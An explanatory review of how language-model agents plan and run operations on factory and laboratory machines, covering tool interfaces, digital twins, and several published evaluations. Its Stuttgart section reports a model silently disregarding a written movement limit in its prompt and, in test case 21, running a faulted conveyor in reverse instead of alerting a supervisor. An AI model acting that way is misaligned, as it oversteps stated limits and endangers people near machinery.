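# How reliably language models plan and run physical operations in factories and laboratories

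## How a language model is connected to machines

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. It has no motors or sensors, so it can explain how to drill a hole in a steel plate but can't drill one on its own. Engineers connect it to machines with fairly ordinary software. They give the model a list of the operations a machine offers, the model writes a request for one of them, and the software passes that request to the equipment and returns the result. Researchers have tried this on conveyors, drills and spray-coating robots in manufacturing, and on microscopes, pipetting robots and furnaces in laboratories.

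A conventional industrial controller repeats a fixed sequence very dependably, but someone has to program that sequence and reprogram it whenever the product changes. A language model offers more flexibility because it can put together a new sequence from a request in plain words. Whether the sequence is right depends on the model and on every piece of software between the request and the motor.

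### From a sentence to a moving robot arm

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, connected a language model to an industrial robot arm that sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. An operator tells the system, "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed." Speech recognition turns the words into text, which the system then handles like a typed request.

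Before the model receives the sentence, software inserts it, along with live data, into a prompt template, the fixed text that gives the model its role, its rules and the available operations. Here the template includes a dictionary of the machine's variables, each with a name, an identifier and a data type. Other templates contain more. The one in *Towards autonomous system* (Xia, Shenoy and colleagues, 2023) has a role and goal, a description of the plant, instructions, worked examples, and a last part that ends with the word "Output:" so that the model continues the text by writing the plan.

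On the spray coater, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, reads the filled-in template and produces text consisting of two tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, so producing one does not itself move the machine. One call would change the variable "application speed" by 20 percent, and the other would write "Apply Coating" into the variable "action".

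A short program extracts the function calls from the model's text and runs the matching Python functions, which do the percentage arithmetic for the model. The functions connect to the machine's programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors and valves in real time. They connect through OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture), the factory standard for reading a machine's data and calling its functions, whoever built the machine. A server on the machine's side lists its variables and callable functions, or methods, and another program connects as a client to read, write or call them. Once the new values arrive, the PLC matches "Apply Coating" to a stored sequence and sends a job number to the robot's controller, and the arm starts to move.

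The software passes the functions' results back to the same model, along with the operator's request and a second template, and the model composes a spoken reply: "I increased the speed by 20% and started the process." The model writes this while the robot is still working, with evidence that two values reached the controller but not yet that polymer covers the wire. It can read status and failure messages from the PLC only because Hofmann and colleagues added a feedback variable for them.

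For longer jobs, the model works in a loop. It reads the situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. A language model used this way is called an agent. Because each result goes into the next prompt, an agent can detect a failure and try something else, but one false report can also cause errors in every later step.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call everything that surrounds the model the "harness": the template, the tool definitions, the memory, the rules for retrying, and the points at which a person must approve. They analyze the model together with its harness, its environment and whoever delegates the task, because changing the available commands or the form of the feedback can alter the outcome even when the model stays the same. A success rate therefore describes the whole combination.

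### What the model is told about a tool

A tool description gives the tool's name, its purpose in plain language, and a schema, which lists its arguments and their types. For example, in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) give their agents a conveyor function called MovePlate, which moves a plate one step along a six-sided belt. Its arguments are the side of the hexagon, the direction of travel, the belt the plate starts on, the belt it should end on, and the plate's number. The model has to work out from these few lines when to call the function and with what values.

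Köhle and colleagues deliberately left the machine's network address out of the list. A separate server holds the address, so an engineer can replace a module and update only that server. By contrast, the prompt for the spray coater contains the machine's access details and the variables' identifiers, and the model must copy the right identifier into each call.

Type checks catch only some mistakes. Before they moved to the spray coater, Hofmann and colleagues gave five models the same 50 commands on a test bench with a real Siemens controller and four sample parameters. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each carried out 48 commands correctly, GPT-5 mini 49, and the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B 45 each. By far the most common error, with nine cases, was a wrong sign, usually a missing minus sign. In one command, the operator wanted the motor speed reduced by 10, but GPT-5 passed 10 to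 the function instead of −10, and the motor sped up. A type check cannot detect this error because 10 and −10 are both valid numbers. A tool with separate "increase" and "decrease" options would at least have required the model to state the direction, so tool design deserves as much attention as the choice of model.

Rules about order are harder to enforce. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff, 2025) separates limits on a single operation from limits between operations. A maximum drill diameter can be built into the drilling function, which then rejects larger values. In the paper's design, a rule that one operation may only follow another is a sentence in the description, which the model has to read and follow.

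### MCP, skills and digital twins

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, gives tools of this kind a common interface. A server offers the tools, and the application that runs the model gets the list from the server, passes it to the model and forwards the model's calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error means the request was well formed but the tool could not carry it out, perhaps because a value was out of range. Applications should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct its call. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

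Vieira da Silva and colleagues tested how well a model uses such messages. They connected Claude Sonnet 4 to three MCP tools: a table of spindle speeds, a real drilling station that the server reached through OPC UA, and a real mobile robot. Asked to drill a workpiece and take it to assembly, the model looked up the speed, drilled the workpiece, and then sent the robot. When the workpiece was at another station, the model had the robot fetch it first. Two other scenarios involved errors. When a drill diameter was missing from the table, the model asked the user for another. When "stainless steel" caused an error because the table listed only "stainless", the model tried the shorter term without asking the user and continued. Both responses were sensible, but the model itself decided when to ask and when to guess, and four successful scenarios are too few to show how often it would decide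 well.

MCP standardises messages, but their accuracy depends on the server. Zhu and Cai argue that open protocols in general let systems work together but don't by themselves make it safe to delegate to those systems. The same is true of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, previewed in August 2026, which sits one layer below MCP and proposes common drivers for laboratory and factory devices.

A server usually offers skills, which are machine operations packaged as single callable units, such as "load plate" or "drill". The control logic beneath each skill stays as the engineers wrote it, including the parts that govern safe starting and stopping. A model that can only call "drill" may choose the wrong diameter, but it cannot set the motor current. How much each skill includes therefore determines how much the model can get wrong and how much it can improvise. Even a correct call can fail.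 The OPC Foundation's *Method Service Set* warns that methods may depend on the state of the plant, and that a method that has just finished may not yet be ready to start again.

A digital twin is a software representation of equipment that describes it, tracks its state and may simulate it. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, places the twin between the model and the machine. The twin supplies the description and current readings that go into the prompt, and it exposes the functions that turn the model's output into operations. Some systems use state injection, which puts the tracked state into the prompt at every step so that the model doesn't have to work out where everything is from its own past calls. Because the model gets its information from the twin rather than the machine, its plans depend on the twin being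 accurate. If somebody has removed a workpiece that the twin still shows, even a logical plan will send the robot to pick it up. Xia lists the need for precise digital representations among the main limitations of the approach.

### Deciding live or writing a program first

In the setups described so far, the model acts while the machine is running, which is called runtime control. In program generation, the model writes a fixed program beforehand, people or software check it, and the program then runs without the model.

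Generating a program in advance allows engineers to catch mistakes before the machine runs. Köhle and colleagues propose letting agents work out a sequence in simulation, test it there, and show it to an engineer before any hardware moves. The machine then repeats the same steps each time, so the model's variability no longer matters. Runtime control may catch faults that a fixed program would miss, because a fixed program handles only the faults its author anticipated. It cannot deal with a silent fault, in which the machine reports success although nothing, or the wrong thing, happened. An agent that compares the expected state with the actual one may notice such a fault. However, the agent also makes a new decision at each step, and each decision could introduce an error such as a dropped minus sign.

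Both approaches go back to robotics research of 2022. In SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), a language model chose among a mobile robot's skills, from a proposed repertoire of 551. For each skill, the system multiplied the language model's estimate of the probability that the skill was a useful next step by a separately trained estimate of the probability that it would succeed from the robot's current position. The robot performed the skill with the highest product, then repeated the process. On 101 tasks in a real kitchen, this weighting nearly doubled performance compared with versions that lacked it. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's Codex write Python programs for robots after seeing a few examples. The programs could include feedback loops, such as one that moves the robot to the right until the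 camera detects an apple. Chemists soon took up the idea. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, published in *Nature* in December 2023, described the GPT-4 agent Coscientist. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) described ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 access to 18 expert-designed tools, and planned and executed the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

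The distinction between the two approaches is less clear in later work. Some systems in the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) compile a generated program into a behaviour tree, a branching controller that restricts what may run and returns feedback during execution.

Models also differ in whether they output words or movements. SayCan used a general language model that produced words and was adapted to the job by prompting alone. Separate networks, which Ahn and colleagues had trained on demonstrations and by trial and error, carried out the skills by outputting the arm's position, the gripper's opening and the base's motion. Newer robot models, often called vision-language-action models, combine the two in one trained network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. A model that outputs movements may close the gripper beside a cup instead of around it. A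 prompted general model works at the level of tool calls, so its typical mistakes are a wrong step, order or value. It is also far easier to replace, since a team can put a newer language model behind the same tools without collecting any robot data.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

Someone who calls such a system reliable may mean only that its plans are executable. A plan is executable if the equipment can carry it out without an error, whether or not it achieves anything useful. This makes executability a weak measure, but it is popular because software can often check it automatically. For example, GPT-5's speed change was executable even though it had lost a minus sign.

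A stronger claim is that the plan reaches its goal. The solve rate is the share of runs that complete the task correctly, and it depends on what the experimenters accept as correct. Hofmann and colleagues counted a command as a failure even if the model set three of its four parameters correctly. They also counted it as a failure when a model asked a question instead of acting. GPT-5 mini's only error in 50 commands was asking the operator to confirm its interpretation, which may be desirable when the machine can injure someone.

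A solve rate of 90 percent could come from an agent that always completes the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth, or from one that fails at random on any of them. A factory can use the predictable agent by not giving it the tenth task. The test bench results don't show which kind of agent a model is, because each model went through the commands only once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency as separate from accuracy, so an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. They also examine whether performance holds up when a tool times out or somebody rewords the instruction, and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those benchmarks involved no machinery, so the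 gap may be larger or smaller on a production line.

The last issue is what happens when the system fails. An agent that stops and calls for help and one that drives a probe into a sample have both failed at their task, but only the second causes damage. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability as a consideration for any system that acts on the outside world. Recovery can be as simple as restoring a backup when the damage is to software, but a ruined crystal has to be grown again.

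## A modular production line in Stuttgart

In 2023, Yuchen Xia and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart connected a language model to a small production line in their laboratory. The line is modular, with separate stations for storage, inspection, machining, painting and laser marking. A mobile robot carries workpieces between them, so each product can have its own sequence of steps. An engineer who knows the machines normally works out that sequence, and the group wanted a model to do it from a request in plain words. Two studies of live control followed in 2024, and Xia defended a dissertation on the whole series in March 2026.

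### Managers and operators

Xia and colleagues divided the work between two kinds of agent. A manager agent receives the request and puts the stations' skills, such as drilling, in order. An operator agent controls one station and turns a skill into calls to individual devices, so the manager doesn't have to handle them. This keeps each task small, but the operator doesn't have the overall plan, so it can't detect when the manager has sent a workpiece to the wrong machine.

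Both agents used the same model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 2022, with different prompts. The facts about the line came from a digital twin, which listed each station's skills and the network address of every operation that software can call. The twin stored this information in a standard industrial format, the Asset Administration Shell. The factory's scheduling software passed the skills on the manager's list to the operators.

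Each agent received all its information in one prompt, wrote one answer, and received no feedback on what the answer did to the line. The 2023 system was therefore closer to program generation than to runtime control, although nobody had to check the program before it ran.

### What the manager's prompt contains

In the manager's version of the five-part template, the role is to manage a production system and the goal is an efficient process. The context gives a few rules, including that every process starts and ends in storage and that moving a workpiece to another station requires a transport step. It also gives each skill a short code: (S1) retrieves a workpiece from storage, (S2) puts one back, (T1) transports a workpiece, (I1) checks raw material, (I3) tests quality, (M1) drills, (M2) mills, (P2) prints a pattern in paint, and (L1) prints one with the laser.

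The instructions tell the model to use only the listed skills, and only those the task needs. They also tell it to think step by step and give a short reason for each step. Worked examples follow, each pairing a request with a finished plan, and the new request comes last. When the team left out the examples, misunderstandings and irrelevant answers became more common.

One of the printed examples contains a mistake. The request is for a steel nameplate with a painted logo, but the plan sends the plate to the laser station and prints the logo there. A model that copied this pattern would produce a plan that runs without errors but makes the wrong product.

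### The returned nameplate

The paper's main example is a complaint. A customer has sent back a wooden nameplate because it should have had a painted logo on the back, and the plate is now in storage. The model answered with (S1)-(T1)-(P2)-(T1)-(I3)-(T1)-(S2), which means:

1. (S1) Retrieve the nameplate from storage.
2. (T1) Carry it to the painting station.
3. (P2) Print the logo on the back in paint.
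4. (T1) Carry it to the inspection station.
5. (I3) Test the quality of the result.
6. (T1) Carry it back to storage.
7. (S2) Store it.

This is a good plan. In both worked examples, the workpiece goes through a raw-material check and then a machining step. The model left out these steps because the nameplate already existed. It also chose paint instead of the laser, despite the faulty example.

The robot's operator agent then has to expand each trip into function calls (T1). For the trip from storage to painting, the model wrote five calls: drive to the storage station and dock, load the workpiece, undock, drive to the painting station and dock, unload. It wrote each call as a sentence containing the function's name and full network address. A short search pattern picked these out of the text and converted them into commands, so a sentence worded differently would have produced no command.

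According to the operator's prompt, the robot travels only between the inspection, painting, machining and laser stations. The list omits storage by mistake, but the model planned the trip from storage anyway. Although the user wanted this trip, the model disregarded a written limit without mentioning it, and the plan would have looked the same if the limit had been real.

The plan also ends with the robot still docked at the painting station, where the next trip starts. If the operator follows the same pattern, its first call will send the robot to the station where it is already docked. The prompt doesn't include the robot's current position. Whether the extra call does any harm depends on how the robot's software handles it.

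### Fifty plans

Xia and colleagues tested the manager agent on 50 generated plans. Of these, 48 (96 percent) were executable, 44 (88 percent) would produce the right product, and 3 (6 percent) used the minimum number of steps. If every successful plan was also executable, four plans would have run but made the wrong product. The paper doesn't include any of the failed plans, so readers can't tell whether the faulty laser example caused any of them.

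The 6 percent is less serious than it looks, because an unnecessary inspection takes time and a trip by the robot but doesn't spoil the nameplate. The figure also depends on which steps count as necessary, which the paper doesn't define. Without the quality test, five steps would be enough for the nameplate, and the model answer above would be two steps too long. The worked examples include inspections, which probably made the model more likely to add them.

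A bigger problem is that the 2023 paper and Xia's dissertation describe the 50 plans differently. The paper describes 50 samples generated for the manager agent in its example, and reports how many solve "the particular task". The dissertation instead describes "50 distinct user tasks", although its appendix reprints the paper with the original wording.

If the team sampled one request 50 times, the result measures how consistently the model handles that request. It would show that this model, given this prompt, got the nameplate wrong about one time in eight, but it wouldn't show how the model would do on a different product. The team had also refined the prompts until they repeatedly gave good results, so the figure would describe a prompt already tuned to its task. If the team instead tried 50 different requests once each, the result measures breadth. We could then expect the model to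 handle most similar requests, but we couldn't tell whether the six failures would recur every time or were bad luck. The original wording fits a single request better, so that is the safest way to read the 88 percent.

The two accounts also differ on what the 88 percent measures. Xia calls it executability in the dissertation, but the 2023 paper reported that 96 percent of plans were executable and 88 percent were correct. In the dissertation, Xia defines a task as executable if it breaks down into ordered steps, each step corresponds to a described service, each service exists in software or as a manual job, and the equipment is available. None of these conditions requires the task to produce the right product. "Optimize factory efficiency" fails the first condition because it is too vague to break down, and "start conveyor" fails the last if the conveyor is offline.

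It is also unclear how many of the plans were run on hardware. The group demonstrated the system on the real line, and according to the dissertation the successful plans ran on it. But the 2023 paper only assesses the generated sequences, which someone could have done just by reading them.

### From plans to events

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved to runtime control in *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation* because a plan written in advance doesn't help when a workpiece gets stuck halfway. Their operator agents read a running log of events on the line and choose one command at a time.

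The log is in plain English, with a time on each entry. Software called a data observer monitors the machines' signals and writes a sentence whenever something relevant changes, such as a sensor detecting a workpiece at the entrance to a conveyor. The same signal can be described differently for different agents, so a bit that changes from 0 to 1 might be reported to one agent as "motor on" and to another as the start of a delivery. Engineers write these translation rules by hand. An agent has no other view of the production line, so a wrong rule would mislead it without leaving any trace in the log.

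The prompt also contains a standard operating procedure for normal operation. For one conveyor, the agent should run the belt for ten seconds when a workpiece arrives, clamp the workpiece at the far end, read its identity tag, ask whether the next station is free, and then either wait or hand the workpiece over. Editing these sentences changes the line's behavior and is much easier than reprogramming a controller, but it is also easy to make mistakes. In the prompt that the paper prints in full, the procedure includes a call to release_workpiece(), but the list of available operations has only release_ready_workpiece_to_next_agent(). Three other names in the procedure are also missing from the list. An agent that followed the procedure exactly would call functions that don't exist, so it has to guess which listed operations the author meant.

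The team tested this system on 100 synthetic situations. Half were routine, with instructions in the prompt, and half were not. Human evaluators judged whether each command was executable and effective. For example, if a workpiece fails to move although the conveyor is running, a command to wait five seconds is executable but doesn't help. The evaluators wanted an alert to a human supervisor instead. GPT-4o scored 88 percent, a version of Llama-3-70B that the team had trained further on the line's logs scored 87 percent, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 53 percent. The team presents the results as a proof of concept.

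### Standard operations and exceptions

Later in 2024, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues built a more formal test, described in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*. A person operated the line by hand through its command interface while the digital twin recorded the events. The team turned these recordings into 100 test cases, each with a complete prompt, the correct next command and a short reason for it. The operating procedure covered the situation in 68 cases. The other 32 were exceptions, such as missing parts and sensor failures, for which the prompt gave no instructions.

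A model passed a case if its command matched the reference. The test compares text, one decision at a time, without needing to run any machines. The team then trained most of the models further on the same kind of data (fine-tuning) and retested them. The table gives the percentage of correct commands.

| Model | All, before | Standard, before | Exceptions, before | All, after | Standard, after | Exceptions, after |
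|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 100 | 41 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75 | 87 | 50 | 95 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen2-72B | 70 | 85 | 38 | 66 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen2-7B | 65 | 63 | 69 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 | 37 | 63 | unusable | unusable | unusable |
| Llama-3-8B | 37 | 53 | 3 | 96 | 99 | 91 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29 | 34 | 19 | 45 | 61 | 9 |

GPT-4o scored 81 percent overall. It got all 68 standard cases right but only 13 of the 32 exceptions, and all its mistakes came in situations that nobody had written instructions for. Factories already automate standard operations well. In the dissertation, Xia recommends conventional controllers for simple, repetitive tasks, where they are more efficient and reliable, and language models for situations too varied to list beforehand. A conventional controller could have handled the standard cases, so the exceptions are the work that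 would justify using GPT-4o, and it got most of them wrong.

A system that has to make many decisions in a row is also less reliable than its score on single decisions suggests. Llama-3-70B got 87 percent of the standard cases right. If its errors were independent, it would make ten such decisions without a mistake only about a quarter of the time.

The exception scores need some caution, partly because 32 cases leave a wide margin of error. Two of the smallest models, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, also beat GPT-4o on exceptions and did better on them than on standard cases. It is unlikely that they understood the line better than GPT-4o did. The reference answer to many exceptions may be to call a supervisor, in which case a model that readily calls for help would score well without understanding much. The published scores aren't broken down in a way that would test this explanation.

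In the earlier test, GPT-4o scored 88 percent on 100 cases, half of them unscripted. Even if it got every routine case right, it must have succeeded on at least 38 of the 50 unscripted ones, or 76 percent, compared with 41 percent here. The gap could be due to the different mix of cases or to the scoring method, since human evaluators can accept any sensible command while a reference answer allows only one.

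### Test case 21

Xia's dissertation includes one of the failures, test case 21, in which conveyor C1 has failed to move forward. The reference answer is to alert the supervisor. The model instead called conveyor_1_run('reverse', 2), which would run the belt backward for two seconds. The stated reason was that this might clear a jam.

A technician might well try the same thing after looking at the belt, but the model had only text reporting that the conveyor hadn't moved. A jam could explain that, but so could a broken motor or a person's hand caught in the mechanism. A type check would have let the call through, as with the lost minus sign on the Siemens test bench, but a controller rule that locks a faulty conveyor until somebody resets it would have blocked the call, whatever the model's reasoning.

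The correctness score counts this failure the same as any other. A model that waits when it should have called for help loses one point, and so does a model that starts a motor during a fault. Two models with the same score on exceptions could therefore pose very different risks.

Human raters also scored each model's stated reason from 1 (implausible) to 5 (plausible), and they gave the reason for reversing the belt a 3. The final version of the paper, which the dissertation reprints, reports that plausible reasons correlated strongly with correct commands. This holds across all the results, but not for exceptions. GPT-4o's reasons for those averaged 4.0, the same as Qwen2-7B's, although GPT-4o was right 41 percent of the time and Qwen2-7B 69 percent. A supervisor who approved commands because the explanations sounded sensible would have approved many of GPT-4o's mistakes.

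### Fine-tuning on the test

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 100 percent in every category, and Llama-3-8B rose from 37 to 96 percent. However, the models appear to have been tested on the same cases they were trained on, so these scores probably don't show how well they handle new situations. Xia and colleagues describe a single set of 100 cases used for both training and testing, and they mention no cases held back for the final test. They write that they trained the models on this fixed set to find out whether a model can learn how the machine operates. The amount of training data is also consistent with a set of 100 cases. On the study's online page, *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Models*, Xia reports 0.2 million tokens, or word fragments, which is about 2,000 per case and a reasonable length for one prompt with its log and answer.

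The scores after training therefore show mainly that the models could reproduce answers they had already seen. The final version compares the training to programming, which is fair, because an exception whose answer is in the training data is effectively another standard operation. The 100 percent score is useful to anyone who can list the situations a machine will meet, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o learned to handle a fault it hadn't seen. A fairer test would train the model on some kinds of fault and score it on others. The 2024 preprint mentions a separate experiment with held-out data, in which memorizing the examples seemed to be less of a problem for larger models, but it gives no figures and calls the evidence limited.

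Fine-tuning also made two models worse. Mistral-7B began to produce unusable text. The team lacked the computing power to fine-tune all of Qwen2-72B, so it trained only a small set of added weights, and the model got slightly worse. Xia leaves both models out of the dissertation's table of results and reports 95 to 100 percent accuracy after fine-tuning, a range that also excludes Mixtral's 45 percent. Xia does warn that fine-tuning changes a model's behavior on every input, including ones the engineers never considered, and recommends it only where they know what inputs to expect.

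### Delay, variation and approval

The system's developers acknowledge that the same request can produce a different plan each time. Engineers can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, since temperature controls how random its word choices are. Xia and colleagues doubted in 2023 that this would be enough, because the decision would still rest on probabilities that nobody can explain. They called for additional constraints on the output.

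Speed is another limit. In the 2024 production system, a decision took between a tenth of a second and one second on a local server with two high-end graphics processors, and between one and ten seconds through a cloud service. Because a workpiece on a moving belt can travel a long way in ten seconds, Xia and colleagues consulted the model only when the line could pause, or when nothing that happened in the meantime would affect the decision. The model can therefore help with a missing part, but it is too slow to respond to a collision as it happens.

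The last limit is that the system still needs human approval. Xia and colleagues consider any accuracy below 100 percent too low for direct control of a machine, and suggest that the model propose actions for a supervisor to approve. People supervised all the experiments on the line, and nobody tested the system unsupervised where safety was at stake. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, takes a similar position, calling direct use in safety-critical plants unacceptable because of the models' varying output, hallucinations and lack of physical understanding. Schall proposes validating a model's actions against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how its pipes, valves and sensors connect. This check would not be affected by a plausible explanation that might mislead a tired supervisor. However, it can only catch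 mistakes that the diagram makes visible.

The first model in these tests dates from 2022 and most of the others from 2024, so GPT-4o's 41 percent on exceptions is a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would perform. Newer models have done well on simple commands, as the GPT-5 models did on the Siemens test bench in 2025. But those commands involved no faults and resembled the standard cases, on which GPT-4o already had a perfect score. Fault recovery has since become a research subject. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangoz, 2025), for example, combines it with continuous process control in a single design for chemical plants. Tests that deliberately introduce faults, such as those in a simulated factory with hidden faults, can show whether newer models have closed the gap between standard operations and exceptions.

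## A simulated six-module factory with hidden faults

In October 2026, Köhle and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich published a test of whether a model would notice a fault, work out its cause and still finish the job. The Stuttgart tests couldn't show this because they scored one decision at a time. Köhle's team gave agents whole production orders in a simulated factory and hid faults in some of the machines. One machine, for example, reported that it had inserted a block when it had done nothing.

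### The factory and its software

The factory makes a plate that holds up to five wooden blocks. The blocks come in ten types, and an order can include a block rotated by 180 degrees. A hexagonal conveyor has one module on each side: a plate dispenser, two assembly modules (only the second can rotate blocks), an inspection station, a recycling module that removes the blocks from rejected plates, and a delivery module that transfers the finished product to a mobile robot. The factory is modeled on a real demonstration line, but every experiment ran in software.

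Plates travel around the hexagon on an inner belt. Each side also has a short outer belt, which is the only place a module can pick up a plate. Adding blocks therefore requires bringing the plate to the right outer belt, loading it into the module, inserting the blocks, and unloading it, in that sequence. The simplest order needs at least 18 tool calls, only five of which insert a block.

Each module has its own MCP server, which offers the module's OPC UA methods to the model as tools. An assembly module has one tool for loading and unloading, one for inserting a block, and one for asking a person to refill an empty magazine.

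A program called the state tracker records where every plate is, which belts are occupied, which blocks are left and how each inspection turned out. The simulated factory sends it a message after every change, and the software puts the latest record at the top of every prompt. This state injection also lets the software delete old parts of the conversation.

A second program uses the same record to filter the tools. Before each call to the model, the program removes every operation that is physically impossible at that moment. For instance, the model can't request an inspection until there is a plate inside the inspection module. When a plate is waiting at the recycling module, the model may only be able to load that plate, move it on, or put another plate on the conveyor.

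The filter should make almost any plan executable, so executability is a poor measure of the agents in this factory. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, found that this kind of filter can make agents less successful. On 102 synthetic office tasks, averaged over four models, agents succeeded 83 percent of the time when they saw all 100 tools, 65 percent with only the executable ones, and 99 percent with only the next useful one. The filter may well help in a factory, but Köhle and colleagues never ran their agents without it.

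Both programs depend on an accurate record. When a belt falsely reports that it has moved a plate, the simulation sends no update because the plate hasn't moved, so the tracker presumably still shows it in its old place. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, but the agent would then receive two conflicting reports, and the tracker's would be correct. A real line would need a sensor to provide the correct report. If the tracker relied on the belt's own message instead, it would repeat the error, and the filter would offer the wrong tools.

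### One agent, a coordinator or six peers

The group tried three ways of dividing the work. In the first, a single agent has every tool in the factory, and its prompt covers the layout, the workflow and all the orders.

In the second, the agent that controls the conveyor also acts as an orchestrator. It sends written tasks to six specialists. Each specialist can operate only its own module, and it makes its tool calls and reports back in text. The orchestrator's prompt specifies which module handles which blocks and what to do after an inspection.

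The third arrangement has six peer agents and no coordinator. Each agent runs its own module and the piece of conveyor beside it. When it finishes, it moves the plate along and messages the next agent. It can contact only some of the others, and it has only its own part of the orders.

These arrangements also differ in more than who talks to whom. Each has its own prompts, and the single agent gets a longer history and more tool calls because it has to do everything. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparisons of agent teams often fail to control for such differences. It kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same across 260 configurations and found that the best arrangement depended on the task. Teams scored 57 to 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research different things in parallel,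 but 39 to 70 percent lower on a planning task whose steps had to follow one another. A production order looks more like the planning task, so one might expect the single agent to do best in the factory.

### Six ordinary orders

Each arrangement attempted each of the nine tasks ten times, for a total of 270 runs. Every agent used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that Google released in spring 2026. The group ran a compressed version on a single workstation graphics card, because delays at a cloud provider would have distorted the timings. They set the temperature to 0.3 instead of zero so that an agent might try different remedies in different runs.

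Gemma 4 is good at using tools for a model of its size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page reports a score of 86.4 percent on a retail tool-use test, compared with 6.6 percent for the older Gemma 3 27B. It is still much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The first six tasks contained no hidden fault. The agents had to fill an order from one assembly module, first with one type of block and then with five, and later from both modules. They also had to request a refill, replace a defective block after a failed inspection, and handle two orders at once. All three arrangements solved all six tasks in every run, except that the orchestrator failed the sixth task once.

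The orchestrator was also the most economical. In four of the six tasks it used the smallest possible number of calls in all ten runs. The peers once took 70 calls for a job that needs 41. (One figure in this part of the results looks wrong. The orchestrator's solved runs on task 6 start at 32 calls, but the stated minimum for that task is 36.)

The agents performed 41 correct operations in a row, many more than one would expect from the 2024 Stuttgart scores. But the filter helped them by removing many possible mistakes, and the prompts described the procedure.

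### Three hidden faults

In the last three tasks, something in the factory is faulty and nobody tells the agents. The table gives the share of runs solved, with the range of tool calls in brackets. The minimum number of tool calls assumes the agent already knows about the fault, so no agent could be expected to match it.

| Hidden fault | Minimum calls | Orchestrator | Peers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
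| Task 7: all blocks in the first assembly module are defective | 18 | 20% (258–292) | 90% (35–92) | 100% (23–77) |
| Task 8: the first assembly module reports insertions it hasn't made | 18 | 70% (44–230) | 100% (25–59) | 100% (26–52) |
| Task 9: one conveyor segment reports moves it hasn't made | 21 | 100% (26–71) | 50% (35–62) | 40% (59–88) |

In task 7, all the machines' reports are accurate. The insertions work, and the inspection station correctly rejects the plate. The agent has to notice the repeated rejections and switch to the second assembly module, which has good blocks of the same types.

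The single agent did this every time. In one trace, it guessed that the first assembly module might be producing defective blocks, which was easy to test, and wrote, "maybe I should try the other assembly module".

The orchestrator solved the task in two runs. In the other eight, it went back and forth between the assembly and inspection agents until time ran out. Trying again is the right response to one bad block, as task 5 required, but the orchestrator kept trying long after it had stopped making sense. Its prompt, which tied blocks to modules and fixed what should happen after an inspection, may be partly responsible. Köhle and colleagues don't raise this possibility and didn't test another prompt. Splitting up the knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the peers also had a narrow view of the factory and still solved the task in nine of ten runs.

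In Task 8 the fault is truly silent, because the first assembly module reports each insertion as a success but places no blocks. The problem shows up at inspection, and the agent then has to decide which of two machines is at fault. The peers and the single agent succeeded in all ten runs, and the orchestrator succeeded in seven. One of the orchestrator's successful runs took 230 calls, so it probably got stuck in a similar loop.

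The remedy is the same as in task 7, yet the orchestrator improved from 20 to 70 percent. A missing block may be a better clue than a bad one. An agent can attribute a bad block to chance and try another, but chance doesn't explain why a block the module has just inserted is missing.

The results reverse in task 9. The conveyor can't move a plate clockwise from the dispenser's side to the first assembly module, although every attempt returns a success message. The plate has to go counterclockwise around the hexagon instead. The orchestrator found this route in all ten runs, the peers in five and the single agent in four.

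Köhle and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's success to its overall view of the conveyor and its narrower job of only routing and coordinating. The second reason seems more important, because the single agent also had a view of the whole conveyor and the same tool for moving plates, but it had to keep track of assembly, inspection, recycling and delivery as well. In its failed runs, it kept retrying the same part of the route until it timed out. They also mention that the single agent ran out of tool calls, so it might have succeeded in some of these runs with a larger allowance.

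The peers had a different problem, because each agent controls only its own piece of conveyor and a plate sent the long way around has to pass four other modules. Several agents therefore have to learn about the fault and pass the plate on in an unusual direction. The group reports that the diagnosis got weaker as it went from agent to agent.

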